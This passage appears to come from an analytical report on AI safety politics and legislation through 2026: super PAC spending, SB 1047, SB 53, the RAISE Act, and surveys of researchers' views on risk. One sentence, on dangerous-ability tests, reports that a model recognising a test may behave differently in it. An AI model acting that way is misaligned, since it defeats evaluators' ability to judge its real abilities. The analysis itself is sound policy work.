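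*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Public First still called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The group had believed that both parties needed to take up the issue, and its network had set out to win allies in both. But most of the Republicans the group had spent money to elect were not going to Congress, which left most of the network's new allies in one party.

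The rivalry between OpenAI's backers and Anthropic's also reached into the Democratic Party. In September, Janssen (2026) raised the possibility that AI money would divide the party, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Three days after the election, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) predicted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party would fracture, because many different kinds of Democrat had won and they did not agree on what to do about AI.

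### Whether AI decided the election

Polls seemed to disagree about how much AI mattered, mainly because they asked different questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What is the most important issue in deciding your vote? (New York Times/Siena, October, own words) | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC, October) | 3% chose AI data centres |
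| What drove your vote? (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% chose AI |
| How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote? (NBC exit poll) | 56% called them crucial or a major factor |

The exit poll shows that many people cared about data centres, but not that the issue changed many votes. A voter concerned mainly with high prices can still call data centres a major factor, especially if the voter blames them for the electricity bill.

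Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued that the 3% in NBC's poll was a large rise from almost nothing in 2024. It also reported that Democrats who advertised heavily about data centres tended to do worse than those who did not, which was awkward for its headline. It attributed this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, so the subject no longer set the parties apart. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races tried the message more often.

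Hashim (2026), writing in Transformer, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, named many causes of the result but singled out AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties had campaigned, talking about jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to worry about AI and technology. Hashim's view fits the polls best. It is also consistent with what WilmerHale observed, since candidates will talk about a subject that worries voters even when it decides few votes.

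### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Some people thought the danger still lay ahead. In September 2025, two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a popular book about extinction, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* urged funders to keep away from attempts to build a mass movement. Leicht expected populists to capture the movement, and opponents to use it to discredit everyone else who worked on AI safety. A split between Republicans and Democrats was not his main prediction.

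Leicht argued that people join a movement for a simple demand and measure success by it, so a change of demand feels like betrayal. But useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, he wrote, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht therefore expected members to drift towards related causes that are easier to grasp, such as jobs, the environment and anger at large companies, particularly before a populist presidential election in 2028.

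He also thought that organising public support could make it less persuasive to politicians. In his account, 99 senators turned against the moratorium on state laws because they believed that the opposition was genuine. Blackburn and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had voiced it on the right. A politician cares about 5,000 activists mainly because they seem to reflect the mood of far more voters, and they are much weaker evidence of that mood if it turns out that a foundation recruited them. Leicht reported that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking safety funders and dismissing advice they could link to those funders.

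The moratorium is a less clear example than Leicht suggests. 80,000 Hours later said that philanthropy had funded the successful campaign against it. If so, organised money and real public feeling worked together, and the money did not undermine the effect. Leicht replied that PauseAI's role had been tiny compared with Bannon's. He may be right, but then the example is of a small campaign that did no visible harm, and it can't show what a large one would do.

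By November 2026, part of Leicht's forecast had come true without the movement he feared. Anger about AI had become tied to electricity bills and corporate power, and the populist groups that benefited drew support from unions and Democratic donors. Safety campaigners had not built this coalition, so staying out of mass politics would not have prevented it. But they did not control it, which was Leicht's main point. He preferred narrow groups that represent a specific constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that had worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

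Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy had answered the worry about partisan conflict in the spring of 2025. He took it seriously, especially for people from places like Berkeley, where nine in ten voters had chosen Kamala Harris. But he thought about four hours of training could teach a well-meaning advocate not to compare AI to global warming or COVID. He also advised groups to hire staff from both parties and to support only bills with sponsors from both. He argued that this kind of advocacy does no harm.

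He blamed the community's partisan trouble on Biden's executive order, which by definition had no Republican co-sponsors. He thought the order would have reduced the danger only slightly, because a company could report that its model seemed risky and then release it anyway. One reader defended the order for making safety tests more visible and bringing the regulation of training into ordinary debate. Another believed it had permanently turned Republicans against AI safety. Green-Lowe found the Republican staffers he met in 2025 less hostile than that. They were willing to discuss catastrophic risks but were waiting to learn the administration's position.

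Green-Lowe ran a lobbying group, so he had an interest in calling lobbying safe. His claim also covers only advocates who follow his rules. Public First mostly followed them, but voters' choices upset its balance between the parties. Still, the event in this record that most clearly set Republicans against an AI safety policy was an executive order, which owed more to officials and their advisers than to public pressure.

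### What could have caused the divisions

Protests, Biden's order, industry lobbying and a new president all arrived within two years, so the order of events alone cannot show which one mattered. Green-Lowe made a related point about opposition to bills. Four technology companies employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and some of them were bound to fight a strict law whenever anyone proposed it. The fight would follow the proposal without the advocates' style having caused it. Each explanation does, however, lead one to expect something different:

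| Possible cause | What one would expect to find | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups' public campaigns | Party gaps on a pause or on safety, widest among people who know the campaigns | No gap on a pause in spring 2023; little gap on safety in Congress by 2026 |
| Biden's order | Republican opposition that names the order and weakens when Republicans lead | The 2024 platform named it; some Republicans in Congress backed protection for AI whistleblowers in 2025 |
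| Industry money | Pressure on both parties, aimed at people who write AI laws | Industry groups gave to both parties and opposed authors of state safety laws |
| A new administration | Republicans follow the president's position | Staffers waited for it, but Republican senators rejected the state-law ban |
| Data centres and jobs | Division over local costs and work | Parties in Congress split over data centres; voters mostly did not |

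Industry money is the cause most closely tied to safety advocates' own actions. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reported that many of Leading the Future's backers despised Scott Wiener, a California state senator, for his work on two AI safety bills. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored the earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Leading the Future's donors also opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a safety law. In Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, Bores presented his willingness to resist them as a reason to elect him. Advocacy for particular laws did provoke donors, but a quiet adviser who persuaded Wiener to write the same bill would probably have provoked them just as much.

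Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced the donors' tactics and some of their staff to cryptocurrency companies' earlier campaign to win over Washington. This suggests that AI companies would eventually have bought political influence even without the safety bills, though the bills may have determined when they started and whom they attacked first.

Much of the conflict in 2026 was over data centres. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek, about three times the total spending of the safety and populist groups. This message had already worked for Abigail Spanberger, who won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 after linking high utility bills to data centres that she said should "pay their fair share", as GZERO Media noted. Neither she nor most of the candidates who copied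 her needed to make arguments about superintelligence.

The campaigns may still have helped create the demand that Biden's order answered, and so contributed to the Republican reaction against it. A survey experiment could test their direct effect. Researchers would describe the same safety law to three groups of Republicans and Democrats, telling one that PauseAI supported it, another that Biden did, and the third nothing about who supported it. They would then compare the gap between the parties in each group. Britain offers another comparison, because PauseAI and Control AI have campaigned there for years without an order from Biden or a network like Leading the Future. If British parties divided over AI safety anyway, campaigning would be a more likely cause of the partisan conflict.

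Congress will provide another test in 2027. Hashim expected it to pass a law within a few months requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thought Democrats' large majorities would reduce their need to compromise. WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic senators in mid-November, five short of the 60 votes that most bills need. If Democrats write the law and recruit only the five Republicans they need, it will be much harder to repeal than Biden's order, but Republicans could attack it in the same way in their next platform.

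## Were the bills rushed and badly designed?

Nora Belrose and 1a3orn warned in 2023 that AI laws would go out of date, burden researchers and give officials too much power. Advocates and legislators have since written enough bills to test these warnings. The earliest draft from a safety group had several of the faults critics expected. The state laws that passed came about two years later, and they require so little of companies that the more serious criticism is that they are too weak.

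### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

When the Center for AI Policy introduced itself to LessWrong readers in August 2023, it called for licensing "frontier" AI. A model would count as frontier if it met any one of several tests, such as scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, or being trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The center said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

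Readers quickly showed that this was wrong. Dozens of modified versions of Llama 2, Meta's free model, already scored above 70%, and the trillion-token test covered nearly every language model of the previous six months. One reader searched a model-sharing site for "Llama-2", found 3,276 models, and concluded that each would need government review. The center replied that it had set the score just above Llama 2's 68.9% to stop people from building on anything stronger, and that existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe. It then dropped the token test, reworded its claim about developers and promised to exempt existing open models. Belrose thought that if the center had not considered what its tests would cover, its lobbying was likely to do more harm than good.

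Some of these critics doubted that AI would ever take over, and another reader suspected that this doubt was the real reason for the dispute over thresholds. But a reader who took the danger seriously pointed out that, because algorithms keep improving, a limit low enough to stay safe for a decade would soon cover most people who work on generative AI. Redrafting could not fix this problem, and the reader advised the center to admit it.

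The center published its full model bill, a draft law for legislators to adopt, in April 2024. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a new federal agency that would sort AI systems by how much concern they raised:

| Level of concern | Systems at this level | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ operations | None |
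| Medium | Larger systems with a small chance of a dangerous ability | Register the training plan and test monthly; stop and report after scoring 80% on any listed test |
| High | Those with a dangerous ability, or at or near the frontier | Get separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and release |
| Extremely high | The agency would define these within 12 months | The agency would set conditions for release within 30 months |

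Three officials, chosen at random, would decide each permit application within 60 days. Developers would be strictly liable for harm, and could not argue in their defence that an AI's misbehaviour was unforeseeable. Anyone who trained a model after the agency refused a permit could face 10 to 25 years in prison. In an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt AI development, for up to a year without approval from Congress.

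Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with most of the bill's aims and went through it clause by clause in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. He called it forceful, flawed and thoughtful, and found these problems among others:

- The 10²⁴ threshold was too low. GPT-4 had taken about 20 times as much computing.
- Officials would score each application partly on the applicant's reputation, but the bill set no pass mark. An administration could refuse a permit to a company it disliked.
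- Training without applying for a permit was a lesser crime than training after a refusal, so a developer who expected a refusal had a reason not to apply.
- Companies could appeal more than once, though the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model.
- A high-concern model with freely available weights would fail five of the eight tests for release, but the bill avoided saying that it banned such models.

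Other sympathetic readers thought the bill might do too little. Jules Robins, who answered Mowshowitz's call for readers, feared that developers might train powerful models on scattered ordinary computers, which hardware monitoring would miss. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* complained that the bill seemed to treat America as the only country with real computers.

Libertarians objected to the whole idea. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the state's permission to publish. If courts treated AI models as speech, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. The bill provided the last two, but its scoring system did not set clear enough standards. Neil Chilson attacked the bill in Reason, and Jason Green-Lowe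 replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that it exempted harmless systems such as weather forecasting and that its emergency powers would lapse after two months, not six, unless the president approved them.

The bill had no sponsor in Congress when it came out, according to *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a notice on LessWrong. A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a new version that exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and required independent auditors to check the rest. The center had earlier wanted to register training runs that cost about $1 million at 2023 prices, but the new version exempted nearly everyone except the largest companies. The change answered the objection that the bill would burden small developers, but the center ran out of money two months later, and Congress passed neither version.

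### California's first attempt

California's legislators began more slowly. In September 2023 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an intent bill, which outlines a plan for people to comment on before the full law is written. His office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that companies would have to test their most advanced models, tell the state how they would respond to signs of danger, and be liable for harm from foreseeable risks. The bill drew partly on quiet advice from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and both Christiano and Katja Grace praised it.

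Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. The legal database AGORA reproduces the final text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). That text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations.

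Before training a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut down all copies the developer controlled. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would ban release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

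An early version had asked developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities. That would have been difficult, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. On 15 August Wiener made his largest set of amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

| Subject | Before | After |
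|---|---|---|
| Fines | Possible even if a violation did no harm | Only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements of compliance | Perjury, which is a crime | No new criminal liability |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
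| Modifying someone else's model | No permanent exemption | No duties for anyone who spent less than $10 million |
| Specific tests | Planned before training | Recorded before release |
| Safety plans | Sent to the regulator | Published, with sensitive parts removed |

Calvin said some people had feared that the bill would allow fines before any harm occurred, and others had feared the cost of a new agency. The exemption for modifying models was meant to protect open-source developers. In *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Crouse (2024) credited Anthropic with amendments. Some changes strengthened the bill, since the public would now see the safety plans and auditors would have to follow binding rules.

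The bill won large majorities in both houses. The Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed it by 49 to 15 in late August, and the Senate then accepted the amended text by 29 to 9, according to two releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

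People who feared catastrophe disagreed mainly about the details of SB 1047. Scott Alexander was sceptical at first because people on Twitter said it would ban open-source AI or even all AI. He wrote in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that Zvi Mowshowitz had read the bill more closely and shown it to be pretty good. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* called it "the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". According to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote to the governor that the amendments had "substantially improved" the bill and that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Amodei was a worried expert, but he also ran a company the bill would regulate, so his letter belongs partly with the industry's objections.

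Opponents outside the safety community had a broader complaint. *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued that the bill would hold back American innovation and undermine better federal work. The second argument looks weaker now, because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the main federal policy of that period, five months after California's vote.

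Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and held large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks.

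These objections are hard to reconcile. A law that covered small models would burden the small developers whom many opponents wanted to protect. A rule based on the setting in which AI is used would suit a system that helps a hospital make decisions, but not a model that can help someone build a weapon, because such a model is dangerous in any setting. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. He understated the bill's reach, because it also prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

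### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an early draft required outside audits from 2030. The final law does not include that requirement. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the bill became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June.

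| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train |
| Harm in question | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage |
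| What they must disclose | A safety framework; a report on each new model; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A safety plan; safety incidents within 72 hours |
| What is forbidden | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk; for large developers, breaking their own framework | False statements in safety documents; releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
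| Highest fines | $1 million per violation | $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones |

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the New York bill as it stood before Governor Kathy Hochul acted on it. She signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for judging models by their size, but SB 53 uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. The duties changed much more than the threshold, since SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and doesn't ban releasing a dangerous model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in an analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain how they handled catastrophic risks.

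The additional year of work did not remove every drafting problem. Under SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, when a warning is too late to prevent the first harm. SB 1047, the older bill that critics had called rash, was better designed in this respect because it would have required a report of any theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

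SB 53 is broader than New York's RAISE Act in another way. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the RAISE Act counted a harm only if the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in it and the harm was a probable consequence of those actions. California's law has neither condition, so a more remote risk can trigger its duties.

### Clark's ratchet and the value of weak rules

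Jack Clark of Anthropic took the danger seriously but made a careful case against strong laws. In 2024 he looked back at OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2, which he had helped with, and wrote that he had come to believe that in policy "a little goes a long way". He thought people should push for a few ideas that would be good in any future and avoid betting on measures designed for one particular future. He argued that governments rarely give up power, so the power people give them today is the least they will have later.

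Clark was therefore increasingly at odds with proposals for licences, new agencies, limits on open models and a worldwide pause. He mentioned America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to have discouraged reactor construction. He also warned that people who think they are fighting for humanity's survival may not notice how unpopular their ideas are, and may create opposition that would not otherwise exist. He remained confident that governments should measure what AI systems can do and monitor their effects on society.

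Trevor Levin had counted the same ratchet effect as an advantage when he recommended small reforms. He and Clark may both have overestimated how hard policies are to reverse, since Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. But laws are harder to undo than executive orders, so Clark's warning applies best to permanent agencies such as the one in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

SB 53 is close to what Clark recommended, since it mainly gives the government information. In 2026 a writer on the EA Forum asked how much such light rules reduce the risk of extinction. The writer wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone could prove it safe, and thought weak rules could do little directly to stop AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. They might still help in three other ways:

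- They could give governments knowledge and staff that stronger laws would need.
- They could bring frightening incidents to light while there was still time to stop.
- They could make politicians more willing to pass stronger laws.

The writer found little evidence for the third benefit, the one Levin hoped for. A 1983 review of studies on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, found mixed results that sometimes pointed the other way. Weak laws could also convince legislators that they had done enough. And campaigning for them takes time that advocates could spend on stronger ones, although supporting a bill that is already moving takes very little time.

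The writer assessed several kinds of rule separately, and judged limits on exporting advanced chips and protection for whistleblowers favourably. The writer considered tests of dangerous abilities useful but overrated, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The writer saw only a minor gain in making companies publish safety frameworks, because most leading companies already did so and would drop their promises when these became inconvenient. Requiring companies to follow their frameworks might lead them to promise less.

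A weakness of SB 53 is that it lets companies decide what they promise. A large developer must follow its framework, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These clauses would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The law does make companies explain such changes, which is worth having.

The writer concluded that weak rules are good and strong rules are much better. Clark would presumably reply that this ignores the harm of giving governments the wrong powers. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high has good reason to accept that harm, but the case for weak rules does not depend on accepting it, because reporting laws create few powers that anyone could misuse.

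Federal proposals in 2026 partly supported both the hopes and the fears about light rules. In June, OpenAI suggested writing California's and New York's laws into federal law and stopping states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under that plan, weak state laws would become a limit on what states could demand. But in July, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced a bill that went further than SB 53. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* reports that the bill would license outside organisations to verify companies' work and allow emergency orders to suspend a model, even one used only inside a company. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects.

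The state laws gave federal legislators a model, but may not have made them want to copy it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the mood in Washington changed in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. He called an earlier draft by the same two members the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

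### How the predictions fared

California did not make its laws in a panic. Two years passed between Wiener's intent bill and SB 53, with public hearings, a veto and an expert report in between. Wiener returned with a new bill within months of the veto, so legislators did not lose interest, as some had feared they would after passing something useless. SB 1047 was more rushed towards the end. Its largest set of amendments came about two weeks before the final votes, which gave legislators little time to consider a different regulator and standard of care.

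The prediction about thresholds has held up best. The Center for AI Policy's 70% test was out of date before anyone could propose it to Congress. SB 1047 had a similar but less obvious problem. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum. At the rate of progress the anonymous lab researcher assumed, a developer could match a $100 million model from 2024 for about $10 million in 2026, and the law would not cover the new model. The minimum would have protected start-ups, as its supporters wanted, but it would also have weakened the law each year.

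Companies also changed how they train models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation relied on the assumption that progress comes mainly from ever larger initial training runs, and that recent events had undermined this assumption. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computing power a developer uses to improve a model after its initial training. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though legislators would have to adopt them.

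The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large AI developers rather than particular models. SB 53 does this to some extent with its revenue test, but a new company can spend billions before it has much revenue. The FRONTIER Act would also count a company's spending on AI, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* expected this to cover such companies. These changes show legislators learning from earlier drafts, but they also support Belrose's and 1a3orn's broader point that a fixed rule for AI will need frequent revision.

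The center's first proposal risked harming safety research, because it would have required licences for work on models that many academics and hobbyists used. The later bills mostly avoided this. Under SB 53, a university group that studies someone else's model is not a developer unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, and SB 1047 did not cover small modifications. Neither bill contains anything like the agency 1a3orn described, which turns down a harmless interpretability experiment. The bills' effect inside companies is harder to judge, because their text cannot show whether compliance work is taking up a safety team's time.

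It is too early to know whether California or New York will keep powers they no longer need. Those powers are modest, since officials mainly receive reports and fine companies that break the rules. The center's bill would have been a much better test of this, because it gave a permanent agency wide discretion over who could build AI.

The Trump administration introduced something like a licensing system in 2026 anyway. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* called the change surprising, because Trump had largely put speed ahead of safeguards until the abilities of Mythos became known. His June 2026 order asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but this was voluntary and the order stated that it did not require a licence. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to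 keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

In 2023, critics worried that new safety laws would give officials broad discretion to approve or block AI models. Their fear of that discretion was reasonable, but the administration found the power in an existing law with another purpose. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The center's bill gave officials too much discretion, but it would have required them to decide within 60 days, allowed companies to appeal and made the agency report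 to Congress every year.

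## Did researchers turn away, and did the warnings come too early?

In 2023 Richard Ngo and Andrew Critch feared that a hostile style of campaigning would alienate AI researchers, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that that year's warnings would look silly by 2028. Surveys show no general turn against safety work among researchers, though the campaigns did worsen an old dispute with people who study AI's present harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh was worried because he thought dangerous AI was probably more than a decade away, an assumption that looked much less safe by late 2026.

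### Researchers before and after the campaigns

AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace leads, happened to survey machine-learning researchers shortly before the campaigns and again shortly after most of them. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the second survey, conducted in autumn 2023, which received 2,778 replies (15%) from people who had published in six conferences and journals.

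Both surveys asked participants to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Smaller, randomly chosen groups answered a more direct question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI.

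| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median estimate | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, average estimate | 14% | 9% |
| Researchers who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median and average | 5% and 15.7% | 5% and 16.2% |
| The same through loss of control, median and average | 10% and 20.5% | 10% and 19.4% |
| Researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority | 69% | 70% |
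| Year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better | 2060 | 2047 |

Researchers' concern fell on the broad question and barely changed on the two direct ones, even though they now expected human-level AI 13 years sooner. Support for safety research had risen from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, before the 2023 campaigns, and it held steady afterwards. If the campaigns had provoked a backlash against the whole subject, support should have dropped. But the campaigns also persuaded few researchers who were not already worried.

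Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that most researchers did not share the apparent consensus of 2023. About 55% of those surveyed that autumn thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current rate.

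The 5% figure drew criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and her colleagues themselves mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. This sensitivity makes 5% a poor measure of the danger, but it matters less when comparing two years that used the same wording.

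### A survey that found other worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got a very different result by asking an open question. They invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take the survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3.4% answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" with a concern about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

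The two results are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3.4% also covers only one of several related categories. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment raises the total to as much as 12%, though this may count a few people twice because one answer could fall into up to three categories.

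Each survey's best-known result fits the views of the people who ran it. Grace had argued for slowing AI down, while O'Donovan and his colleagues describe AI safety as favouring speculative risks over immediate ones. Grace's AI Impacts survey also had a higher response rate. The 7.6% that O'Donovan and his colleagues report counts everyone who started their survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the analysis used responses from 4.3%.

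One of their findings bears on Jan Kulveit's fear that warnings about powerful AI encourage people to build it. Researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely than others to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is consistent with Kulveit's account but doesn't prove it, because the researchers who worried may not be the same ones who wanted rapid development.

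### Signs of growing concern since 2025

Later evidence points towards more concern, but none of it used the AI Impacts questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. These 25 prominent researchers do not represent the whole profession, but their answers show where opinion was dividing.

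In the newest survey, from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress. Some of that difference may come from the wording, because the 2023 question asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic and told them to assume that every project changed speed equally.

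Public statements show a similar shift among people who build AI. In 2023, well-known academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed the pause letter, and the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng objected loudly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter on pacing AI development, drew 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

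The signatories were asking for the option to slow down, and many of their colleagues did not sign. Still, the signatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that public alarm had made company researchers treat safety advocates as enemies. They are also some evidence against Critch's prediction that attacks on OpenAI would make its staff less willing to discuss the dangers. Companies may still become more secretive for other reasons. Of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems for internal use.

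### People whom surveys miss

A survey of working researchers leaves out students who disliked the tone of AI safety in 2023 and chose another subject. It can also miss established researchers who avoid the people running it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace wrote that she knew of a few people who had declined for reasons related to their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested they might make up 10% of those who did not respond, though she doubted the share was that high. Her invitations mentioned only the future of AI progress, and people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the headline figure did not result from worried researchers being more likely to respond, but the researchers Ngo had in mind are the most likely to ignore the invitation.

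Even before the campaigns, many researchers thought the alignment problem was important but didn't want to work on it. In 2022, 58% of surveyed researchers called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it was less valuable. So a researcher's absence from safety work after 2023 is weak evidence that activists drove them away.

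Safety research gained new employers after 2023, including the government institutes in Britain and the United States. This growth doesn't show whether advocacy turned researchers away, because the field might have grown faster with quieter advocates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, but this could be because learning about the arguments worried people or because those already worried were more willing to learn. Testing Ngo's prediction directly would require asking doctoral students which fields they had considered and why they had ruled out safety.

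### The quarrel with AI ethics researchers

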